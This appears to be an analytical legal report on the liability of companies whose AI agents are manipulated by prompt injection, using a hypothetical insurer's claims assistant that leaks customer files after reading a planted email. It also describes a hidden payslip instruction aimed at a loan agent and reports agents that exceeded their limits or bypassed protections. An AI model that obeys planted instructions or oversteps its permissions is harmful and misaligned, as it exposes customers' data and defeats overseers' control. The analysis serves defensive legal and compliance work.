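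This was partly deliberate policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier cases for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Under its previous leadership, the FTC had accused Rytr of offering an unfair service, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake product reviews. The agency set aside the resulting order in December 2025, relying on a dissent in which Ferguson had objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Freeman and Bowling observe that Republican commissioners tend to use the unfairness power sparingly, and that Ferguson has disclaimed any role as a general AI regulator unless Congress creates one.

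The FTC has an older reason for caution. In 1978 it proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children on television. *The Washington Post* mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

A company whose agent followed an injection would cite *Rytr*, because that case also concerned wrongdoing by someone outside the company. The comparison helps the model provider more than the insurer. Rytr sold a general tool, and the FTC found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know of its customers' illegal plans. The insurer held the data, chose the permissions and, by 2026, had ample reason to know that strangers could direct the assistant. Every hacking case the FTC has brought, including *Wyndham*, also involved an outside criminal, and the *Rytr*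 decision does not cast doubt on those cases.

The FTC's tone changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) took him to mean that businesses remain responsible for software they have given the power to act. His comparison is less helpful for prompt injection, where a thief instructed the tool. It rules out blaming the assistant, but it does not explain why the insurer should answer for the thief's instruction. To hold the insurer responsible, the FTC would still need to show that the insurer's security was unfair.

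Five days later the agency confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue agents. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each over 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

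An investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and no complaint appears to have followed by early December. The incidents behind the investigation mostly involve agents that exceeded their limits during developers' own tests, so even a successful case might offer little guidance on deployers whose agents are fooled by outsiders. Ferguson also maintains that existing law should be tried before anyone writes new law, but some experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

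That doubt matters less for the claims assistant, because the FTC could write a complaint that hardly uses the word "agent". It would allege that a company gave one account access to 200,000 files, did not monitor the account and ignored warnings about it, much as it alleged against Illuminate. The FTC would not have to argue that deploying any manipulable agent is unfair, a novel theory that its present leadership seems unlikely to try.

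### State attorneys general and sector regulators

Every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce. Many of these laws are modelled on the FTC Act, and many allow fines for a first violation. The FTC took no money from Illuminate, but California, Connecticut and New York together collected $5.1 million over the same theft. State enforcement may therefore cost a company more than FTC enforcement.

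State attorneys general have also taken legal action against AI companies. A group of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety, and California sued separately over the Hugging Face intrusion.

For the home insurer, the state insurance regulator matters most. In New York this is the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and has enforced a detailed cybersecurity regulation since 2017. Besides the risk assessments and penetration tests that McGeveran and Tschider discuss, the regulation requires a company to limit each user's access to what their job requires, review that access at least once a year, and keep records that let it detect and respond to an attack. More than twenty other states have adopted an insurance data security law based on a model law that borrows heavily from New York's regulation.

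New York has already punished insurers for software that gave private data to strangers. In November 2024 GEICO and Travelers agreed to pay a combined $11.3 million after thieves obtained the driving licence numbers of about 120,000 New Yorkers. GEICO's online quoting tool filled in personal details automatically, so a thief could enter someone's stolen name and address and get their licence number. Some thieves used the numbers to claim unemployment benefits. In October 2025 eight more car insurers agreed to pay $14.2 million over similar thefts.

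Like the claims assistant, the quoting tool had authority to look up private records and used it for the wrong person. It used no language model, and the thieves did not need a hidden instruction to exploit it. The state could treat the claims assistant as a more elaborate version of the same mistake without needing a new rule about AI.

The insurer might argue that the regulation's limit on users' access doesn't apply to its assistant, but this argument seems weak. It would rest on the definition of an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent or other person with permission to use the company's systems. "Agent" here means a person or firm acting for the company, and software is not a legal person. But the assistant works through an account that somebody at the insurer created, and the regulation separately requires a security programme that protects customers' information against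 the risks the company has identified. In October 2024 the department also told companies that its existing rules cover risks from AI, though that guidance dealt largely with deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking and the amount of data AI products collect.

The regulation also makes it hard for executives to claim ignorance. Each April, the insurer's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must either certify that the company materially complied during the previous year or admit in writing that it did not. They cannot honestly certify compliance without knowing what the assistant can access.

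## What European and UK law requires of deployers

A European customer whose file the claims assistant leaked can rely mainly on one statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while an American customer has to rely on negligence law, which varies by state, and on whatever a regulator decides to do. The GDPR has applied throughout the European Union since 2018. It requires almost every organisation that handles personal data to keep it secure, lets regulators fine those that don't, and gives people a right to compensation. Britain kept most of the text as the UK GDPR when it left the EU.

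The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The home insurer is the controller of its claims files. The integrator is probably a processor if the assistant runs on its servers. Both controllers and processors must keep the files secure.

### Security appropriate to the risk

Article 32 of the GDPR requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". To find that level, an organisation has to consider the state of the art, the cost of each measure, what it does with the data and why, and how likely and severe the harm to people might be. Its examples of suitable measures include encryption and regular tests of whether the security works.

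Article 32 considers cost, likelihood and severity, as Learned Hand's formula does, but adds the state of the art. Lawyers usually take "state of the art" to mean measures that are available and known to work, even if most companies don't use them. An insurer therefore could not justify giving its assistant every customer file by showing that most of its competitors do the same. But if no filter on the market stops every prompt injection, Article 32 cannot require the insurer to use one that does.

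### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data from them was online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia rejected her claim because outsiders had committed the crime, she had not proved any failure in the agency's security, and, in the court's view, she had suffered no damage.

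She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how to interpret the GDPR. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice disagreed with most of the Sofia court's reasoning.

The judges agreed with the agency on one point, that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because Article 32 sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. They added that the GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that its measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if every breach proved they were not. A deployer can likewise argue that a successful prompt injection does not by itself prove that its security was inadequate.

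But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The court based this on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. It also reasoned that controllers have more incentive to prevent breaches when they bear the burden of proof, and that the right to compensation would be much weaker if victims had to prove what was wrong with a company's security. The Eleventh Circuit had a similar concern in *Ramirez*, but it only relaxed what a complaint must contain and left the burden of proof on the victim.

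The judges also said that a national court assessing security should first identify the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the company's measures were appropriate to those risks. The court must examine how the company applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy is not enough. An expert's report may help, but the court doesn't always have to order one and can't treat one as automatically decisive.

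### What the insurer would have to prove

Suppose the insurer sells policies in Ireland, and a customer sues there after the email about the leaking roof. She shows that a thief has her file. The insurer then has to prove that its security was appropriate, and it produces the integrator's test results, an invoice for a filter and a written policy on AI.

The court would first consider the risks. By late 2026 the insurer could hardly deny that a stranger's email might direct the assistant, and the theft of 200,000 files would be severe. The court would then consider the insurer's security measures. Even if it had a good filter, the insurer would have to explain why the assistant needed access to every file while reading one email. An insurer that had limited the assistant to the sender's own file, and could show from its logs that the limit worked, would probably succeed even though the model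 had been fooled.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Suppose the logs for the week of the theft no longer exist, and nobody can establish whether the filter was running. The customer would usually lose that point in an American negligence case, because she has to prove carelessness, but under the GDPR the insurer would lose it.

Precautions of doubtful value are more open to argument. The Court of Justice said the required measures are intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". A customer could quote that phrase against an insurer that had declined a second filter because it would cost more than it saved. The insurer would reply that Article 32 lists cost among the factors, and that the court repeated the list in the same judgment. That reply seems right, though the insurer would have to prove its figures.

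Under the GDPR, it is also harder than in negligence for a company to avoid liability by blaming the criminal. Under Article 82, a controller that has infringed the GDPR must pay compensation unless it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The court held that, even when outsiders committed a crime, the controller must show that its own failure to comply did not cause the customer's damage.

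This could change the result in the case of the missing filter that would have stopped one theft in five, which a negligence claimant would normally lose on causation. If a European court decided that Article 32 required the filter, the insurer might have to prove that leaving it out made no difference, which is difficult when the filter had a 20 per cent chance of stopping the theft. This is uncertain because the judges also listed a causal link among the conditions for compensation and did not explain in detail how the two rules fit together.

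The downstairs neighbour has as good a claim as the customer. He doesn't need a contract or a special relationship with the insurer, because the GDPR protects anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. The retired teacher would find it harder to claim. The assistant handled a little of her data when it used her email address to send her the thief's message, but she would have to persuade a court that she lost her money because of poor data security. The roofing company could not claim for its deleted appointments, since the GDPR protects only people.

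If a prompt injection makes the assistant leak a file, the insurer owes the customer no compensation under the GDPR if it proves that its measures were appropriate. Her claim in negligence might fail too.

### Fear as damage

The Court of Justice also held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage. The GDPR sets no minimum seriousness for damage, but a claimant must prove that she suffered it, and the national court must check that her fear is well founded in the circumstances. VB would probably have failed in an American federal court, which would have required misuse or some other concrete harm.

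A customer whose bank details went to a thief should be able to prove harm easily, but one whose file held only photographs of a damp ceiling may not. Awards are usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that €100 might be enough for someone who had merely lost control of data scraped from Facebook. But paying €100 to each of 200,000 customers would cost €20 million.

British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, but they may take them into account. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal took a similar view of when fear counts as damage. A pension administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The court held that the officers did not have to prove that a stranger had opened the envelopes, and that their fear could count as damage if it was objectively well founded. That would help a customer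 whose file the claims assistant had sent to an address it made up. It is less certain that British courts will also put the burden of proof on the controller, but the UK text is nearly identical to the EU's.

In England, data protection law may give customers their only realistic claim. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a negligence claim against a retailer that hackers had attacked. The judge saw no need for a duty of care in negligence when data protection law already imposed duties on the company. Customers also find it hard to sue as a group. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of some 4 million iPhone users because the claimant did not prove what each of them had suffered.

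### What the UK regulator has punished

Regulators can act without waiting for anyone to sue. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recently renamed the Information Commission's Office, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Slaughter and May counted six ICO fines under the UK GDPR in 2025, totalling over £20 million. The five it lists as the highest all followed cyberattacks.

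The largest was against Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes for other organisations. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file on 22 March 2023. Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. The company's target was to respond within an hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the device. By then the attacker was inside the network, and went on to gain administrator permissions and take nearly a terabyte of data on 6.6 million people.

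The ICO found that Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, which let the attacker move from one part of the network to another. Testers had reported this weakness at least three times. Some systems holding millions of records had a penetration test only when they were commissioned, and business units did not share the results. Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita £14 million over 2023 data breach* adds that Capita apparently had a single security analyst on each shift.

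An insurer could repeat nearly all of this with an agent. The thief at Capita had to gain administrator permissions, whereas the claims assistant already has access to every file. The assistant could copy them all in a night, so an alert read after 58 hours would come too late to stop it. The insurer's motor department might also discover that a planted sentence redirects its copy of the assistant, and never tell the home claims team.

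The ICO first calculated a fine of £58 million. It reduced this to about £20 million because it was penalising two companies in one group, and because of Capita's finances and admission of liability. It then settled for £14 million.

Integrators have more to learn from the case of Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service. *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (ICO, 2025) reports that hackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). They took data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care there. The ICO fined Advanced £3.07 million, about half of what it had first proposed. Advanced was the first processor the ICO had fined, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*.

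Advanced had installed multi-factor authentication on many of its systems, but hackers needed only one account without it. An integrator would make a similar mistake if it filtered the text of emails but not their attachments, or restricted the mail tool but let the assistant load images from any website. Multi-factor authentication would not have stopped the email about the roof, because the assistant was already logged in.

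In May 2026 the ICO fined a water company and its parent £963,900 after a theft of data on about 633,887 people (ICO, *South Staffordshire Plc and South Staffordshire Water Plc*, 2026). They had left a serious Windows flaw unpatched and had run no vulnerability scans during the relevant period, according to Burges Salmon's *Key takeaways from the South Staffordshire cyber attack and nearly £1m fine*. The comparison with agents is weaker here because a company cannot patch a model's tendency to follow planted text the way it can patch Windows.

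The insurer can't estimate its own fine from the number of files. Advanced paid about £39 per person affected, Capita about £2 and South Staffordshire about £1.50. The ICO also considers how serious the failures were, the company's turnover and what it did afterwards.

An ICO reprimand from October 2026 is the closest match to a careless installation. In January 2012 the IT company Ogi created an account named "Test2", with the password "Password1", while setting up systems for Data Cymru, which helps Welsh public services use data. Nobody deleted the account, and in November 2024 an attacker used it to steal data on 3,300 people, most of them children (Heaton, 2026, *Your IT provider made the account. You both got the reprimand*). The ICO reprimanded Data Cymru as well as Ogi. If an integrator gave the claims assistant access to every file for a two-week trial and nobody narrowed that access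 afterwards, the insurer should not expect to escape responsibility by pointing out that the integrator had created the account.

None of these cases involved a language model. Capita and Advanced agreed not to appeal, so no tribunal has examined the ICO's reasoning in either case.

### What the ICO has said about agents

The ICO published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the report states that it is neither guidance nor formal regulatory expectations, so an insurer does not break the law merely by departing from it. The report does give examples of what the regulator considers poor practice, including agents connected to databases they don't need for their tasks, and agents without measures to secure access, to monitor or stop their activity, or to control how they share information. The claims assistant has most of these faults.

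The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* argues that an agent cannot be held responsible, because it is not a legal entity. A company that lacks full control over an agent's behaviour still decides whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

The ICO also connects an agent's access to data minimisation, a separate GDPR duty to limit personal data to what an organisation needs for its purpose. It writes that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the companies and experts it consulted objected that agents perform better with plenty of context, and that tight limits would greatly reduce what they can do. The ICO replied that lawful development will depend on tools for managing access, which it compares to least privilege. The objection is weak for a claims assistant, because it has a single job.

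This duty could matter more to the insurer than Article 32 because it applies before any attack. A regulator could object to the assistant's access to 200,000 files even if nothing has gone wrong.

The chapter describes attacks that distort an agent's goals or poison its memory without using the term prompt injection. The ICO has used the term elsewhere, in a blog post summarised in Digital Watch's *ICO warns organisations about growing AI cyber threats*. The post lists indirect prompt injection among the threats organisations should prepare for, and recommends layered defences such as least privilege, monitoring, penetration testing and supplier checks. A British insurer would therefore find it hard to claim that its data protection regulator had never mentioned the danger.

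On 8 October 2026 the ICO said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that had bypassed protections or reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Although he was not talking specifically about agents that outsiders had deceived, the GDPR makes the controller responsible for security whether its software malfunctions or a thief manipulates it. His remark therefore applies to the claims assistant more easily than the FTC chairman's comparison of agents to tools does.

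The ICO published a 37-page call for evidence on the same day. It sets out how the regulator currently interprets the law on six themes, including security and accountability, and asks companies how they cope in practice. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the document creates no binding rules. The answers will help shape a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. Until that code exists, deployers must use general guidance and cases like Capita's to work out what Article 32 requires.

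### The Spanish position

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published guidance on agents in February 2026. The guidance treats an agent as a tool that an organisation has chosen for handling data, so the organisation keeps its duties as controller. It also recommends limiting the data an agent can reach and what it keeps in memory, where a planted instruction could otherwise persist.

The AEPD was also in the news in September 2026 over a breach in which the attacker used an AI agent. The company had notified the agency of the attack, as organisations must generally do within 72 hours of discovering a breach. According to *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026), the agent logged into the company's network, found a flaw in an application, changed personal data and obtained invoices. The AEPD cautioned that its information came only from the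 company's notification. The company had not deployed the agent, so this was not an injection, and the case does not show how the AEPD would judge a deployer whose own agent was deceived.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how dangerous their use is. Stevens & Bolton point out that neither the Act nor its recent amendments expressly address agents, so an agent's classification depends on the job it does. An agent is high-risk if its job appears in an annex to the Act, which includes screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and dispatching emergency services. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

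The annex covers insurance only when AI is used to assess risk or set prices for life and health cover, so the home insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. An EU insurer must still follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required financial companies to manage and test the security of their computer systems, whether or not they use AI. Software like Workday's, which helps employers reject applicants, would usually be high-risk. A listed system can be exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

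Classifying systems by purpose is awkward for general assistants. A company might buy one to schedule meetings, and a manager might then ask it to rank 300 job applications. Under the Act, a deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for what this report calls the integrator.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were not ready. As of December 2026, therefore, the two articles most relevant to injection do not yet bind any deployer.

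Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers, rather than deployers, to ensure that high-risk systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. That description fits prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Because the article requires resilience and measures appropriate to the risks, a single successful injection would not, as under the GDPR, prove a violation.

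Article 26 covers deployers. Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications, and an applicant hides a line in a payslip telling the agent to rate him as a safe borrower. Once the article applies, the bank will have to:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor how the agent works, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
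- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

If the provider's instructions required a person to check every document containing hidden text, and the bank had switched that check off to save time, the bank would have broken the first rule even if no one had exploited the gap. If the bank had followed the instructions and the agent was still fooled, the next question would be whether the provider had complied with Article 15.

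Companies that break these rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, so they will have to claim under the GDPR, national law or, for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

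## What must be disclosed before and after an attack

The law regulates what a company says as well as how well it protects personal data. The home insurer must not mislead people about the security of its claims assistant. It may have to warn them of a danger it knows about, and it must report certain incidents.

### Claims that an agent is secure

In a policy statement on deceptive business practices, the FTC (1983) explained that a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

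1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to show that anyone believed the statement. It also presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers do not care about.

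Suppose the insurer's website calls the claims service "secure". That is riskier than a slogan such as "peace of mind for your home", which the FTC would probably ignore as puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security", but the FTC alleged that it did not use multi-factor authentication or monitor for threats. In its complaint, the FTC also objected to GoDaddy's claim that its security was reasonable. By that reasoning, "secure" implies that the insurer has taken basic precautions, which is false if its assistant can open 200,000 files while reading one stranger's email. If the assistant can open only the sender's file, the word is probably acceptable, because a reasonable customer doesn't expect perfection.

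"Protected against prompt injection" could mean that the insurer has installed some protection, or that such attacks don't work. When a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. A homeowner would probably take the phrase to mean that the attacks don't work. The integrator could more safely use it in a brochure for security engineers, since the FTC judges a statement aimed at experts by what those experts know.

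A company that publishes a block rate acknowledges that some attacks succeed, but it can still mislead people about where the number came from. An integrator that advertised a claims assistant with Claude Opus 4.6's perfect coding result, but left out the model's much worse results on a graphical interface, would deceive its buyers even though the coding result was real. The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, is a close parallel. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that Workado could not support the accuracy it claimed for text in general because it had trained its model mainly to classify academic writing.

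The insurer could more easily defend a narrow statement, such as "while it answers your email, our assistant can open only your file". Its engineers can check that this is true, and the insurer can use its logs to prove it later.

A disclaimer may not correct a misleading headline. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warned that many people never read fine print. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on AI accuracy. As DiResta describes the proposal, the FTC says that a disclosure hidden in the terms of service does not change what consumers expect. In the same proposal, the FTC accepts that a wrong output is not in itself a violation, but says that a company may deceive people by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to companies that misrepresent how likely an injection is to succeed.

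Saying nothing is usually safer than saying something false, because an omission is deceptive only if it makes a claim misleading or leaves customers with a reasonable but false expectation. The insurer may not have to mention the assistant unless it tells customers that only trained staff see their files. The FTC has limited power over insurers, but state insurance laws also ban misleading advertising.

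### What SolarWinds shows about claims by investors

Investors may also complain that a company misled them about its security. The best-known case concerns SolarWinds, which sells network management software. In 2020, attackers widely believed to be Russian intelligence officers put malicious code into an update to its Orion product. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in 2023.

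*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes how Judge Paul Engelmayer narrowed the case in July 2024. He dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements puffery. He also rejected a new theory that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on accounting controls, because those rules protect the integrity of financial transactions.

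The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website that detailed its access controls and password rules. SolarWinds wrote it for customers, but Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* notes that investors could read it too, so it could support a securities claim. The SEC alleged that the company knew of "widespread and persistent failures" in the practices the statement described, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024).

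In 2025 the SEC agreed that SolarWinds had in fact given employees access according to their roles and enforced complex passwords, as it had claimed in its Security Statement. That November, the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case without a settlement payment, so no court decided whether the statement was misleading.

If the home insurer is a public company and the sentence about opening only one file is false, the sentence is specific enough to support a claim by investors. "We take security seriously" probably isn't. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* suggests that the SEC may now be less willing to bring fraud cases over such statements. Private investors can still sue, but they usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

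A more basic limit is that securities law protects investors. A policyholder whose file went to a thief can't use it unless she also owns shares in the company, and the same goes for the downstairs neighbour and the retired teacher. They may still benefit indirectly, since opponents in other lawsuits can use a company's security statements as evidence of negligence, as Tannenbaum and colleagues warn.

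### Anthropic's warning to its investors

A company about to sell shares has to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that an earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, directly addressed the possibility that customers and users would bring legal claims over agents. Anthropic said it was unsettled how existing law applies to agents. It could not say whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when those actions would bind the company that deployed the agent. It also warned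 that an agent with deep access to a customer's systems could delete data or move money in ways that are hard to reverse.

The warning mainly protects Anthropic against investors who later complain that nobody told them of the risk. It does not show whether Anthropic would be liable for an agent manipulated by prompt injection. Someone suing the home insurer could cite it as another public sign that deployers should have expected trouble.

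A risk warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had warned of possible privacy problems without mentioning a serious one it had already found. The home insurer might face the same complaint if it told investors in April that attackers "could" manipulate its assistant when its logs had recorded one doing so in March.

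### Whether a warning to customers is enough

The insurer could write to all 200,000 customers, at almost no cost, to warn them that criminals may be able to trick its claims assistant into disclosing their files. But a customer who reads this can't change the assistant's permissions or filter the insurer's mail. She could switch insurers, though another may use the same assistant, or she could leave her bank details out of her claim and wait for a cheque.

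Under the English statute on dangerous premises, a warning counts only if it enables the visitor to be reasonably safe. In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), Lord Denning illustrated this with premises that visitors could reach only by a rotten footbridge. A notice saying the bridge was dangerous would not protect the occupier from liability, because visitors had no other way in. The notice would be enough if there were a safe bridge a hundred yards away and it directed visitors there. Although the statute concerns premises, the reasoning fits the insurer's case well.

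American law reaches a similar result. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a company that has given an adequate warning can still be negligent if some danger foreseeably remains and it fails to take further precautions. The insurer could remove nearly all the danger by restricting which files the assistant can open, so a warning letter is a poor substitute.

If the insurer let customers choose to have a person handle their claims, and kept the assistant out of those customers' files, a warning would give them a real choice. The warning would still not help the downstairs neighbour, who gave a statement about someone else's leak and may not know that the assistant exists.

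Warnings are much more useful after an attack than before one. A customer who knows that a thief has her Social Security number can freeze her credit. If the insurer announces that someone has been sending false demands for release fees from its real address, the retired teacher may hear of it before she pays. A company that knows about a continuing fraud and keeps quiet is in a far worse position than one that never sent a general letter about prompt injection.

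### What a provider's test results oblige a deployer to know

A warning from the model provider to the insurer is different, because the insurer can act on it. Providers publish test results in system cards and include warnings in their commercial terms. The security blog Secure Agentics reports that these terms typically state that outsiders may be able to coerce the model and that the customer is responsible for evaluating its outputs. An insurer that accepted such terms would struggle to claim it wasn't warned.

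No general rule requires a deployer to read a system card. A court would ask what a reasonable company of its size would have found out, and treat the deployer as if it had known that. A large insurer with a security department should probably know which model its assistant uses, what the provider's prompt-injection results were in the setting closest to a claims inbox, and whether the tests included the safeguards the insurer has. A small broker could more reasonably ask the integrator for this information in writing.

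Given these results, the insurer should plan for attacks that succeed, but it need not calculate its own risk, which no published rate makes possible. If the card has no results for agents that read email, nobody has shown the insurer the relevant test, and it has reason to commission one.

The objection is that this rewards providers for publishing warnings and leaves their customers to deal with the danger. The ICO shares some of this concern. In its January 2026 report, quoted by Secure Agentics, it accepts that users may not always be able to carry the burden of governing agents and that suppliers may have to build in controls. For now, though, the insurer can't answer a customer's claim by pointing to the provider's warning.

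### When an email to a stranger is a breach

Every American state requires companies to notify people of certain data breaches. Most statutes define a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition" of personal information, and some, including New York's, also cover unauthorized access. The insurer might argue that neither occurred, because its assistant had permission to open the files and send mail, and nobody broke in.

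That argument is wrong because it considers the assistant rather than the thief. The test under the statutes is whether someone without authority obtained the data, and the thief did. California exempts good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" for the company's own purposes, which might cover the assistant when it opened the files if a court counted software as an agent. But the exemption does not apply if the data is further disclosed without authorisation, as it was here.

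If the assistant invented a builder's address and sent a file there, the insurer's duty to notify the customer could depend on who received it. No one acquired the file if the address belongs to nobody. If a stranger opened the message and promptly deleted it, many states would excuse the insurer from notifying the customer after an investigation found little risk of harm, but California's statute has no such exception.

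Many claims files would fall outside these laws, which typically cover a name combined with data such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number or medical information. A file containing a name and photographs of a damp ceiling, for example, would not be covered.

The GDPR covers far more. It defines a breach as a security failure leading to the accidental or unlawful loss, disclosure or alteration of personal data, or access to it, so sending a file to a stranger counts whether a thief or a hallucination caused it. The insurer, as controller, must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The photographs might not need a report, but a file with bank details almost certainly would.

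### From the first log entry to the last deadline

Suppose the insurer is listed on an American stock exchange and has customers in California and New York, and in Ireland through an Irish company. The integrator supplies the assistant across the EU as software that customers install. The dates are invented. Each deadline is the latest the rule allows, and most of these rules also require companies to act promptly.

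| Time in 2026 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday 19 October, 02:10 | The log records the assistant opening files at 100 times its normal rate. An alert goes out, and nobody reads it. |
| Monday, 09:00 | An analyst reads the alert, cuts off the assistant and starts to investigate. |
| Tuesday 20 October, 15:00 | Mail server records show that customer files went to an unknown address. The insurer tells the integrator at once. |
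| Tuesday, 17:00 | The Irish company classifies the incident as major. Its first report to the financial regulator is due by 21:00. |
| Wednesday 21 October, 15:00 | The integrator's early warning under the EU Cyber Resilience Act is due. |
| Thursday 22 October | The insurer's executives decide that the incident is material to investors. |
| Friday 23 October, 15:00 | Reports are due under the GDPR and New York's rules for insurers, along with the integrator's fuller notification. |
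| Wednesday 28 October | The insurer's public report to the SEC is due. |
| Thursday 19 November | The 30 days for notifying customers in California and New York end. |

In the table, the GDPR's 72 hours start on Tuesday afternoon because European regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first. On Monday morning the analyst knew only that the assistant was opening files unusually fast, which could have been a software fault. A regulator might still ask why nobody read the alert for seven hours, but that question would concern the insurer's security, not the notification deadline. The ICO also treated Capita's 58-hour delay as a security issue.

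The insurer won't know everything by Friday, but the GDPR lets it report in stages, beginning with what happened, roughly how many people it affected and what the company is doing about it. In New York, the 72 hours start when the insurer determines that a reportable incident has occurred.

A public company's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity incident to the SEC starts only after the company determines that the incident is material. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, it then has four business days to report the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so the loss of 200,000 files may qualify, but the loss of one almost never would. The rule requires the company to decide whether an incident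 is material without unreasonable delay, so it can't put off the decision to avoid the deadline.

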